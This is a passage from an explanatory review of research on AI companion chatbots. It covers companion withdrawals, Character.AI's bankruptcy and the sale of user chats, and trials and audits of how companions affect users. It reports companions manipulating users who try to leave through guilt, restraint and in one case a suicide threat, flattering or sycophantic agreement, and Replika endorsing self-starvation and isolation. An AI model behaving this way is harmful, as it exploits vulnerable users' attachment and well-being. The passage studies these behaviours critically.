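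Users outside the English-speaking world reacted similarly. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, about six months after bringing it back. By then, plaintiffs were already blaming the model for delusions and suicides in lawsuits. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". Some users may have missed the flattery that made the model risky, since one that disagrees more often can seem less warm.

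Do and colleagues tested whether the distress in these cases was part of a wider pattern. They analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the communities affected by 19 of the 30 disruptions in their study, covering the 90 days before each one and the 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and the voice assistant Alexa to account for trends unrelated to companions. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and language about grief became more intense. Several of these increases were larger when the company had removed something the relationship depended on, such as the model itself or romantic conversation.

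The study measures what communities wrote and doesn't diagnose their members. Its software detects word patterns, so it may sometimes mistake talk of a companion's death for talk of suicide. Two weeks is also too short to show lasting harm. No court, regulator or clinical report is known to have attributed a death to the withdrawal of a companion.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's users have so far kept their companions. On 12 October 2026, the company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets an American business keep running while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. It said it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

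Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company backed by an investment fund, won the bidding for the app with a package worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney bid $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or users' chats. As of 5 December the judge had not approved either deal. He will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete the sales around the end of the month.

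The buyer would also get users' conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general objected (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). The chats belong to more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, and Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. The attorneys general said that under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or delete data on request, and could resell the chats. Little is known about the buyer. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reported that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was one day old when Character.AI picked it.

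The company disputes this. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says the buyer will keep the app running and needs the chats so that people can continue using their accounts and characters. It also says the buyer will not receive under-18 accounts or their data. That would remove much of the danger to children, but the sale could still include the accounts of children who claimed to be adults.

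*Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the court has ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office had asked for one. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and quoted a chatbot that promised not to share anything without the user's explicit permission. The chatbot could not keep that promise because the company stores the conversations and decides what happens to them.

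### Who controls the companion

The companies that ran Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o decided to change them or shut them down, and users didn't choose it. The popular fear, by contrast, is that a companion will take control of its user. The company runs the model on its own servers and sets the filters, so it can change a companion's personality overnight. A user may be able to save the persona and some old conversations, but can't keep the previous model or refuse the update. Of the films, *Companion* comes closest to this, because its robot is controlled from a phone, much as Luka controlled Replika.

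Knox and colleagues listed vulnerability to such changes and shutdowns among the harmful traits of AI companions. Even if a chatbot isn't manipulative, the company that makes it can distress users by running out of money, obeying a regulator or releasing a better product.

Luka and OpenAI both gave way to users' protests, at least for a while, presumably in part because they wanted to avoid losing paying customers. Soulmate's users had no such leverage because the business was closing. Lai argues that when a companion exists only on one company's platform, users who want it back have little choice but to protest. A company can make users less dependent on its platform. When the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down after a funding round collapsed, it released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company.

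### When withdrawal protects users

The same control lets a company remove a dangerous companion. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of the disruptions that Do and colleagues compiled. Before Replika's update, children could receive sexually explicit replies. *“Death” of a Chatbot* argues that ending a companion isn't inherently harmful and is often essential. It calls Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors "much-needed", although some users found the loss very distressing. If distress ruled out a change, companies could never fix the companions that people depend on most.

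Grief also doesn't show whether the relationship was good or harmful. People grieve for friends and pets that were good for them, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that attachment to an AI can be meaningful without damaging a person's well-being. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The #keep4o posts strongly indicate that some people loved GPT-4o, but they are weak evidence that it was safe for them.

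A grieving Soulmate user may not have been harmed under Knox and colleagues' definition, because they may still be better off than if they had never used the app. The stronger complaint is that the company could have handled the ending better. Luka could have checked users' ages and warned adults before it changed their companions, and its restoration of the old version in March showed that a less abrupt course was possible. A better ending is harder to find for GPT-4o. Keeping it available would have spared its most attached users the loss, but some of them may also have been the people most at risk from its flattery.

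## Month-long trials of attachment and well-being

The people who mourned Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o had chosen those companions. Their posts show how attached they were, but not whether the chatbot's behaviour created the attachment or whether they would have been better off without it. Experiments can come closer to answering these questions because researchers assign the chatbots at random.

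The experiments by Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, are the most direct test of relationship-seeking behaviour. They compared versions of one model that differed in how strongly their behaviour was geared toward forming a bond.

### One model in five versions

The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. As a model like this processes a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers added to the activations at the 31st layer:

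new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) controls the strength of the vector. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it becomes very warm and personal, and at −1, where the vector is subtracted, it becomes cold and formal. The trial used these three settings, along with +0.5 and −0.5.

To find the vector, the researchers assembled almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely.

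The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm, because users can override such an instruction during a conversation. In one test, simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through the conversation. Chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its warmth. Raising λ from −1.5 to +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used, increased the model's score on sycophancy tests from 37 percent to 89 percent. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery, though commercial companions usually offer both.

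For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot with notes from earlier conversations. About nine in ten finished the trial. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

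The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, so they show how a chatbot's manner affects people, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

### Liking fades while attachment grows

In the first session, participants rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful.

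Attachment, by contrast, increased. Separation distress, which participants rated each Friday, averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Much of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Yet they felt less understood by it as the month went on.

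People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in the future. A single session had no such effect a month later, so repeated contact seems to matter. At the end, participants could leave immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

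The effects of warmth on attachment generally peaked at +0.5 and were weaker at +1, perhaps because people dislike a machine that gushes or claims to have life experiences. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their own at +0.28, more than halfway to the +0.5 peak.

None of this measurably changed people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and well-being into a score for each. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05, which makes even a modest average effect unlikely. The effect on social health was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero.

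The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who debated policy, but they did no worse than people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The researchers therefore suspect that the policy debates were beneficial and that the emotional conversations did no direct harm. This explanation is tentative because it again relies on comparing two separate trials.

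Saved notes had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed them, so memory may matter less for attachment than the histories of long-term users suggest. A month with relationship-seeking versions raised people's belief that AI is actually conscious by 5 points out of 100. This is much weaker than Jonathan Gavalas's belief that Gemini was his conscious, captive wife, but participants used the chatbot for a few minutes a day and most still regarded it as a tool.

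### What "one in 23" means

Averages can hide a minority who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their answers about "liking" (how engaging and likeable they found the chatbot) and "wanting" (their separation distress) changed over the month. Both rose for 45 percent of participants and fell for 18 percent. Another 14 percent liked the chatbot more but wanted it less. The remaining 23 percent wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation. Addiction researchers describe a similar split in gamblers and drug users who crave something they no longer enjoy.

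To express how much relationship-seeking added to this pattern, the researchers used a figure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk in the exposed group − risk in the comparison group)

For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. It fell to 11 for people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations, the combination closest to real companionship, compared with people who had neither.

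The published odds ratios imply that roughly 27 percent of people in the companionship-like group showed the pattern, against 18 percent of those who debated policy with a cold chatbot. Most of the people who showed it would probably have done so anyway. These results don't mean that one user in 11 becomes addicted.

The pattern is also not a diagnosis. The researchers classified people by the direction of their trends, so someone who became slightly sadder on Fridays and slightly more bored during the week could qualify without neglecting work, losing sleep or trying and failing to stop. The trial was unlikely to detect compulsive use, because it paid people to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule. Under Knox and colleagues' definition of harm, wanting something more while enjoying it less would count only if it left the person worse off, and average health scores did not show this.

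Still, the comparison was randomized, and the effect was larger when the two ingredients of companionship were combined. This is good evidence that design can lead some people to want a chatbot they enjoy less.

### Heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, is often cited as proof that chatbots make people lonely. It followed 981 people who together sent ChatGPT more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

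The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. The engaging voice, which had reminded people of *Her*, made no clear difference either. OpenAI had said in its summary of the research that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use, but the paper's revised abstract doesn't support the claim that being assigned to those conversations caused an increase.

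Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, heavy use may have made people lonely, lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more, or a bad month may have caused both. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it, but these people may have differed from the start. OpenAI itself describes such links as correlations.

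*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper, adds data from ordinary use. Very heavy users in that data also reported more signs of dependence. This is further evidence that the correlation holds among ChatGPT users, but it doesn't explain why.

Every participant in the trial used ChatGPT, so even a clear difference between text and voice would not have shown whether using it was better or worse than using no chatbot.

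### Short-term relief from loneliness

Much of the evidence of benefit comes from shorter experiments. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who led the study of Replika's 2023 update, reviews them in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which includes several of his own studies. According to the review, people felt less lonely right after talking to an AI companion. The relief was about as great as after talking to a human stranger, and greater than after watching YouTube or writing in a journal. The main reason seems to be that they felt heard.

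People who used a companion daily for a week felt this relief repeatedly, but it did not build up over the week. A companion may therefore help someone through a bad evening without making them less lonely next month. That fits the Oxford trial, in which relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood right after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the weeks.

Contact with other people may relieve loneliness more lastingly than a chatbot does. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day they texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas objects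 that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. New students also have a particular reason to want contact with a fellow student, who might become a friend.

A six-week trial at several universities, co-authored by De Freitas, found more favourable results for AI companions. Students who received a companion designed for wellness reported better well-being, less loneliness and a stronger connection to their university than students who received nothing. Because the comparison group had no alternative activity, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the companion and how much would have come from any wellness programme. It does suggest that a companion designed to support a student's life outside the app can help.

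In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 wrote that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so the students were less likely to be giving an answer they thought was expected. These 30 were more often depressed than the other students surveyed. Of the whole sample, 90 percent were lonely, compared with 53 percent of similar students elsewhere.

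The students' answers don't establish that Replika prevented any suicides. Suicidal thoughts often pass without leading to an attempt, and the survey had no comparison group. It also couldn't include anyone who had died, and would probably miss people who had quit the app because it made them feel worse. Like the accounts of grieving families who blame a chatbot, the students' accounts are sincere and sometimes detailed, but they can't show what would have happened otherwise. The same is true of Jaswant Singh Chail's statement that Replika's words had made him stop.

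### Studies of companion apps themselves

Kirk's and Fang's teams used general-purpose models, while the students in the survey used Replika. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with it or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. De Freitas reports that Replika had no overall effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had a greater influence on their dealings with other people, but the researchers had not randomly assigned that perception.

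Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. This is good evidence against the idea that nearly anyone who tries a companion app forms a habit of using it, but weaker evidence about people who seek one out. De Freitas cites a study in which regular Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked their chatbot below all their human relationships.

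PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes another controlled study, in which college students who used Replika became less lonely and more resilient. PsyPost notes that these students probably knew which group was supposed to improve, and this may have influenced their answers. Having the comparison group play word games reduces that problem, because both groups then have an activity.

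People who already use companions may also bring their habits to a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a plain research chatbot once a week. By the third week, they saw it much as they saw their own companions. A trial that recruits from the general public will include few such people, so its average may understate how quickly existing users become attached.

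Longer studies can follow committed users, but without random assignment. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and, about a year later, 439 of them again. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to confide in it more and use it more for companionship at the second survey. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

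Zhang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with the fear that a companion will crowd out friends, but the links were weak. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time in person went with about 0.15 standard deviations higher well-being. Multiplied together, these give a link of only about 0.02 standard deviations between chatbot use and lower well-being. The same survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being, so participants could have lost friends before they started using chatbots more heavily. Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and those who did may not be typical.

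According to 404 Media, researchers in a larger study questioned more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. People who increased their chatbot use tended to be lonelier later, and people who became lonelier tended to use chatbots more later. Both links were small. Dunigan Folk, a co-author of the study, cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could explain the pattern.

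### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of taking chatbots away, rather than providing them as trials usually do. It randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked for cheating.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the comparison group. Participants in the two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and wider well-being didn't change. Two weeks after the trial, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group.

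Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 percent of these participants, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection, so they were not companion users. Some participants said that without ChatGPT they had asked relatives for recipes or thought through ideas with colleagues. If that explains the result, a chatbot can reduce people's contact with others without flattering them, acting jealous or criticizing their friends. Isolation of this kind could affect many more people than isolation caused by those behaviors.

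Participants in the trial by Zhao and colleagues knew they were giving up AI, so some of the benefit may have come from expecting to feel better or making an effort to see people. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more, but those who used it for more hours a day did not, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that heavy use causes loneliness. The trial still provides better evidence of cause than the year-long surveys do, because participants were randomly assigned to give up AI for two weeks.

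### Small averages and rare disasters

The trials provide little evidence that an ordinary adult who spends a few minutes a day with a friendly chatbot will fall under its control. Chatbots that sought a relationship made people sadder to leave them and keener to return, but only by around 6 points out of 100, and with no measurable loss of social health. A minority came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and companionship-like conditions made this more common. These effects are weaker than the dependence in some of the documented cases, and much weaker than obedience to a chatbot.

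Kirk and colleagues also had the chatbots discuss moral dilemmas with participants and try to influence how much of a £5 bonus they gave to charity. This is an important test of control, but the results are being saved for another paper. Attachment doesn't necessarily imply influence, since a person could be fond of a chatbot and still ignore its advice.

The trials also kept participants away from the conditions in which the gravest cases arose, so their experience was different even with the same model. All of the Oxford participants were adults, and they used the chatbot for ten minutes on weekday mornings. They could press a button to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, though nobody did so except for a technical fault. The researchers also gave them educational material on their assigned topic each week and resources on relationships with AI at the end. These precautions were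 ethically necessary. In contrast, Sewell Setzer was 14 and used Character.AI for ten months, and the 13-year-old girl in the clinical report stayed up for five hours at night with her chatbot.

Recruitment can unintentionally exclude vulnerable people. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who could not bear to be without their AI companion would probably have declined, and they would have been the most informative to study.

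Even a trial with no such filters would be too small to rule out rare disasters. About 800 people in the Oxford trial had a relationship-seeking version for the month. If such a chatbot caused a psychotic breakdown or a suicide attempt in one of every 10,000 users each month, the chance of seeing even one case among 800 people would be about 8 percent. Among a million users, it would harm 100 people a month. If one participant did become seriously ill, the researchers could not tell from a single case whether the chatbot was responsible. Rare benefits are just as hard to detect, so trials of this size can't show whether Replika saved any of the 30 students who credited it with stopping their suicidal thoughts.

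## What companions say to users who are distressed or trying to leave

The month-long trials measured how people felt on average, which reveals little about the particular replies that might hurt someone. Other researchers have studied conversations, either collected from real users or generated with a language model playing the user. These studies can show how often a product writes a worrying reply, but they can rarely show that the reply harmed anyone.

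### Goodbyes

Knox and colleagues predicted that companions would be hard to leave. Julian De Freitas and his co-authors tested one form of this in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They first found that nearly a quarter of the users they studied on three apps said goodbye before leaving, more often after longer conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

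The researchers then audited six popular apps, collecting 200 replies from each. Each time, in a new account or a fresh conversation, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a prewritten farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the replies were real, although the paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells".

Two people classified each reply. They found manipulation in 59 percent of replies from PolyBuzz, 57 percent from Talkie, 31 percent from Replika, 26.5 percent from Character.AI and 13.5 percent from Chai. The average for these five apps is 37.4 percent. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies, and including it would lower the average to about 31 percent.

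The table lists the tactics and how long people stayed when the researchers later tested five of them in an experiment. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Average time people stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds |
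| Guilt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye, for comparison | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 16 seconds |

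The audit can't show whether the companies wanted these replies, since a model playing an affectionate character might write clingy goodbyes anyway. But Flourish's result shows that a company can avoid them. Among the other five apps, Chai, which Pierre used, had the lowest rate, although it did badly on another kind of safety test, failing to direct users to support services.

### Why people stayed

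In the experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave by pressing a button or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The abstract's claim that they increased engagement "by up to 14x" seems to refer to the number of messages, which was close to zero after a neutral goodbye. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, or 82 extra seconds.

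People kept replying because they were curious when the chatbot hinted that it had one more thing to say, and some answered back because its pushier replies angered them. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed. In a sample of 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it. One told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too". Much of the extra engagement came from people trying to leave without being rude.

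In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 43 after the fear-of-missing-out message, 70 after the guilt message and 74 after the restraint message. The difference between the neutral goodbye and the fear-of-missing-out message was not significant. If people's predictions about quitting are accurate, a company has little commercial reason to give up the fear-of-missing-out message, the tactic that worked best.

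None of these participants had a relationship with Jessie. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed participants to continue talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The researchers recruited on social media and directly approached some people who had posted about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such threats are.

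### What real users' conversations contained

The farewell audit covered one moment in a conversation, while Nguyen and colleagues examined whole conversations that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. Three to five annotators read each conversation message by message, looking for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of relational harm.

Seventy-two conversations (63.2 percent) contained at least one overreliance-related behaviour. In 58 of them, the user treated the chatbot as a real companion, for example by asking about its "life as a spy". In 35, the user confided something about their private life. Both are ordinary uses of an app sold as a friend. The behaviours closest to the definition of overreliance were much rarer. In five conversations, users indicated that the chatbot reduced their need for other people, and only one user described struggling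 to stop using it. The 63.2 percent figure therefore counts conversations with a possible warning sign, not people who had become overreliant.

The annotators counted a harm only if there was separate evidence of a bad outcome and the conversation linked that outcome to the chatbot. They would not count a user who was already miserable about a marriage and merely said so. They did count a man who told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, because Replika responded by asking his name and he wrote that he felt it wasn't listening. Another user felt guilty about not making enough time for her companion, much as Knox and colleagues had predicted.

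The annotators found harm in 12 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 with overreliance-related behaviour contained no harm they identified. Even when behaviour and harm appeared together, one may not have caused the other. Some of the association also comes from overlapping definitions, since "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours and "dependency" is one of the 35 harms.

The 10.5 percent figure could also be too low. A transcript doesn't show lost sleep or a neglected friend unless the user mentions it. Only 63 of the users who donated transcripts had usable timestamps, and half of their chat histories covered a few hours or less, which is too short to reveal compulsive use.

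Selection makes both percentages harder to interpret. The original project surveyed 303 users, and 167 agreed to donate conversations. Users with something shameful in their chats may have refused, and users badly hurt by a companion may have deleted the app. Others may have volunteered because they had a dramatic story. Nguyen and colleagues also reasonably excluded pure role-play, but such a filter could remove conversations like some of Sewell Setzer's with Daenerys, which mixed his real feelings with the fiction.

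Public posts have a different bias, towards very good and very bad experiences. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used software to look for signs of addiction in 248,830 Reddit posts about companions. It linked disruption of daily life more often to companions acting as coaches than to those acting as romantic partners. Because the findings rely on software's interpretation of users' own accounts, they don't show that coaching chatbots are more dangerous, but they are a reason to look for dependence outside romances too.

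### How chatbots answered real people in distress

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what companions say when a user reveals distress, asks for help or expresses a strong belief. Its 145 Replika and Character.AI conversations come from the same donation project that Nguyen and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent. It also includes 386 conversations from Hwang and colleagues' four-week study of a research chatbot built on GPT-4.1.

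A language model sorted the users' messages into five categories and the chatbots' replies into seven, such as advice, follow-up questions and agreement with a belief. The researchers estimated how likely each kind of reply was to each kind of message using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain a behaviour. These preferences summarise the chatbot's behaviour and do not show what its maker intended. The method predicted replies about as well as simple counting overall, but better for rare kinds of message.

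When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer advice or other practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because the data combined 112 characters.

GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. The probability that it would ask a follow-up question when a user expressed inner distress fell by about 8 percentage points a week. It increasingly set limits or referred people elsewhere, but it rarely disagreed with them. Chu and colleagues consider this a gradual withdrawal from helping someone in distress.

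That interpretation is debatable. A referral may be what a distressed person needs, and a question isn't always helpful. De Freitas and his co-authors classified questions as manipulation when they pressed a departing user to answer. Chu and colleagues also didn't measure whether users felt better or worse after different replies. Their study is better evidence that a chatbot's behaviour can change over weeks than that the change hurt anyone.

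### Tests with simulated users

Researchers can have a language model play a vulnerable person, since it would be unethical to send a real one to a chatbot to see what goes wrong. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine characters, which a clinical psychologist reviewed. The characters had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or identified as incels (members of an online community of men who resent women for rejecting them). Each one first got to know Replika through small talk, then raised risky subjects from 25 scenarios.

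Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 90.9 percent supported or mirrored what the character had said, and only 1.4 percent refused or set a boundary. The researchers' classifier labeled 15.2 percent of the replies harmful. When a character said they planned not to eat for a day, Replika said it would support them "no matter what". It told a depressed character who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else."

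None of Replika's replies were harmful in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts, compared with 47 percent in the one about social withdrawal and 56 percent in the one about substance use. This may be because its safeguards respond to explicit talk of suicide but not to less obvious signs of danger, such as a user giving up on friends.

The same test on Character.AI produced harmful replies 35.7 percent of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out risks, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversations. The classifier agreed with human labels 86.8 percent of the time, but if about 15 percent of replies are harmful, a classifier that called every reply harmless would be right about 85 percent of the time. The exact percentages are therefore less convincing than the example replies.

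*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of nine general-purpose chatbots. The 810 conversations combined five psychological vulnerabilities with six things a user might want, such as permission to do something risky. An automated judge scored how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was. Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and lower for a control user with no such vulnerability. Newer models generally did better than their predecessors, except for xAI's Grok. Newer versions have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not describe the chatbots people use now.

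Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on. This may be partly because the researchers told the simulated users to try to provoke a failure. Real users seldom try to do that, though someone in a manic state may push just as persistently for agreement.

### Agreement, one reply at a time

In both sets of simulated conversations, the harmful replies were often warm and supportive. In a hypothetical example, a user says she would rather stay in tonight, and her companion tells her that's fine. The next day she says her friends exhaust her, and it sympathises. A week later she says she has stopped answering their messages, and it tells her she is right to protect her peace. Many friends would give the first two replies, but the companion never objects, and each agreement makes the next more likely, as in the conversations that fed delusions.

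A safety test that sends one message and grades one reply would probably pass the first two of these replies. It also can't detect changes like those in GPT-4.1's replies over four weeks. In the donated conversations, fewer than one in ten of the users' messages showed overreliance-related behaviour, so a reviewer who picked a message at random would usually see none.

This explanation does not fully account for the real conversations. Some of the clearest harms that Nguyen and colleagues found came from replies that failed to accommodate the user, such as Replika's question to the betrayed husband. Another user grew frustrated because her companion kept blaming her for her relationship problems. Such harms may be easier to see in transcripts, because people complain to a chatbot that annoys them. Someone whose companion agrees too readily may be content, and any harm would appear elsewhere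 in their life.

Manipulative replies to farewells are another exception to the pattern. A companion may go along with almost everything a user says and then resist when the user says goodbye. Both behaviours suit a character who craves closeness, but the resistance is much easier to detect because a single reply is enough to show it.

### Whether pressure to stay is control

Whether the farewell replies count as control depends on whether the term includes failed attempts. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a safety test for companions, has a "control" category that covers pressuring users to continue "against their stated wish to stop". Many of the farewell replies fit that definition, even if the user ignores them.

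The films' fear is that a person will no longer be able to act on their own wishes. The farewell experiments are evidence against that for people who have just started talking to a chatbot. They stayed for a minute or so, most of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, and the button to end the conversation always worked. The suicide threat that Chen and Hiniker describe is more serious. Between two people it would be emotional blackmail, and someone who loves a companion and half believes it can suffer might find it very hard to leave.

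Small delays could also add up for someone who talks to a companion every night, but the farewell experiments tested only a single goodbye. Chat logs from users caught in delusional spirals provide limited evidence about longer use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. But romantic messages may be more common among people who were going to keep talking anyway.

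Users can also learn to resist these tactics. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk about the farewell research, De Freitas (2026) reported that people were less likely to stay out of curiosity when they sensed that the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had read about manipulative goodbyes and begun to notice how chatbots "manufacture me staying on the app". The user had started to turn away from such platforms as a result.

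## How common the harms are and what the cases share

Tests with simulated users can show that a chatbot gives dangerous replies, but not how many real people receive them or come to harm. To find out how common a harm is, researchers often start with an incident database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms compiled mostly from news stories.

### What incident databases count

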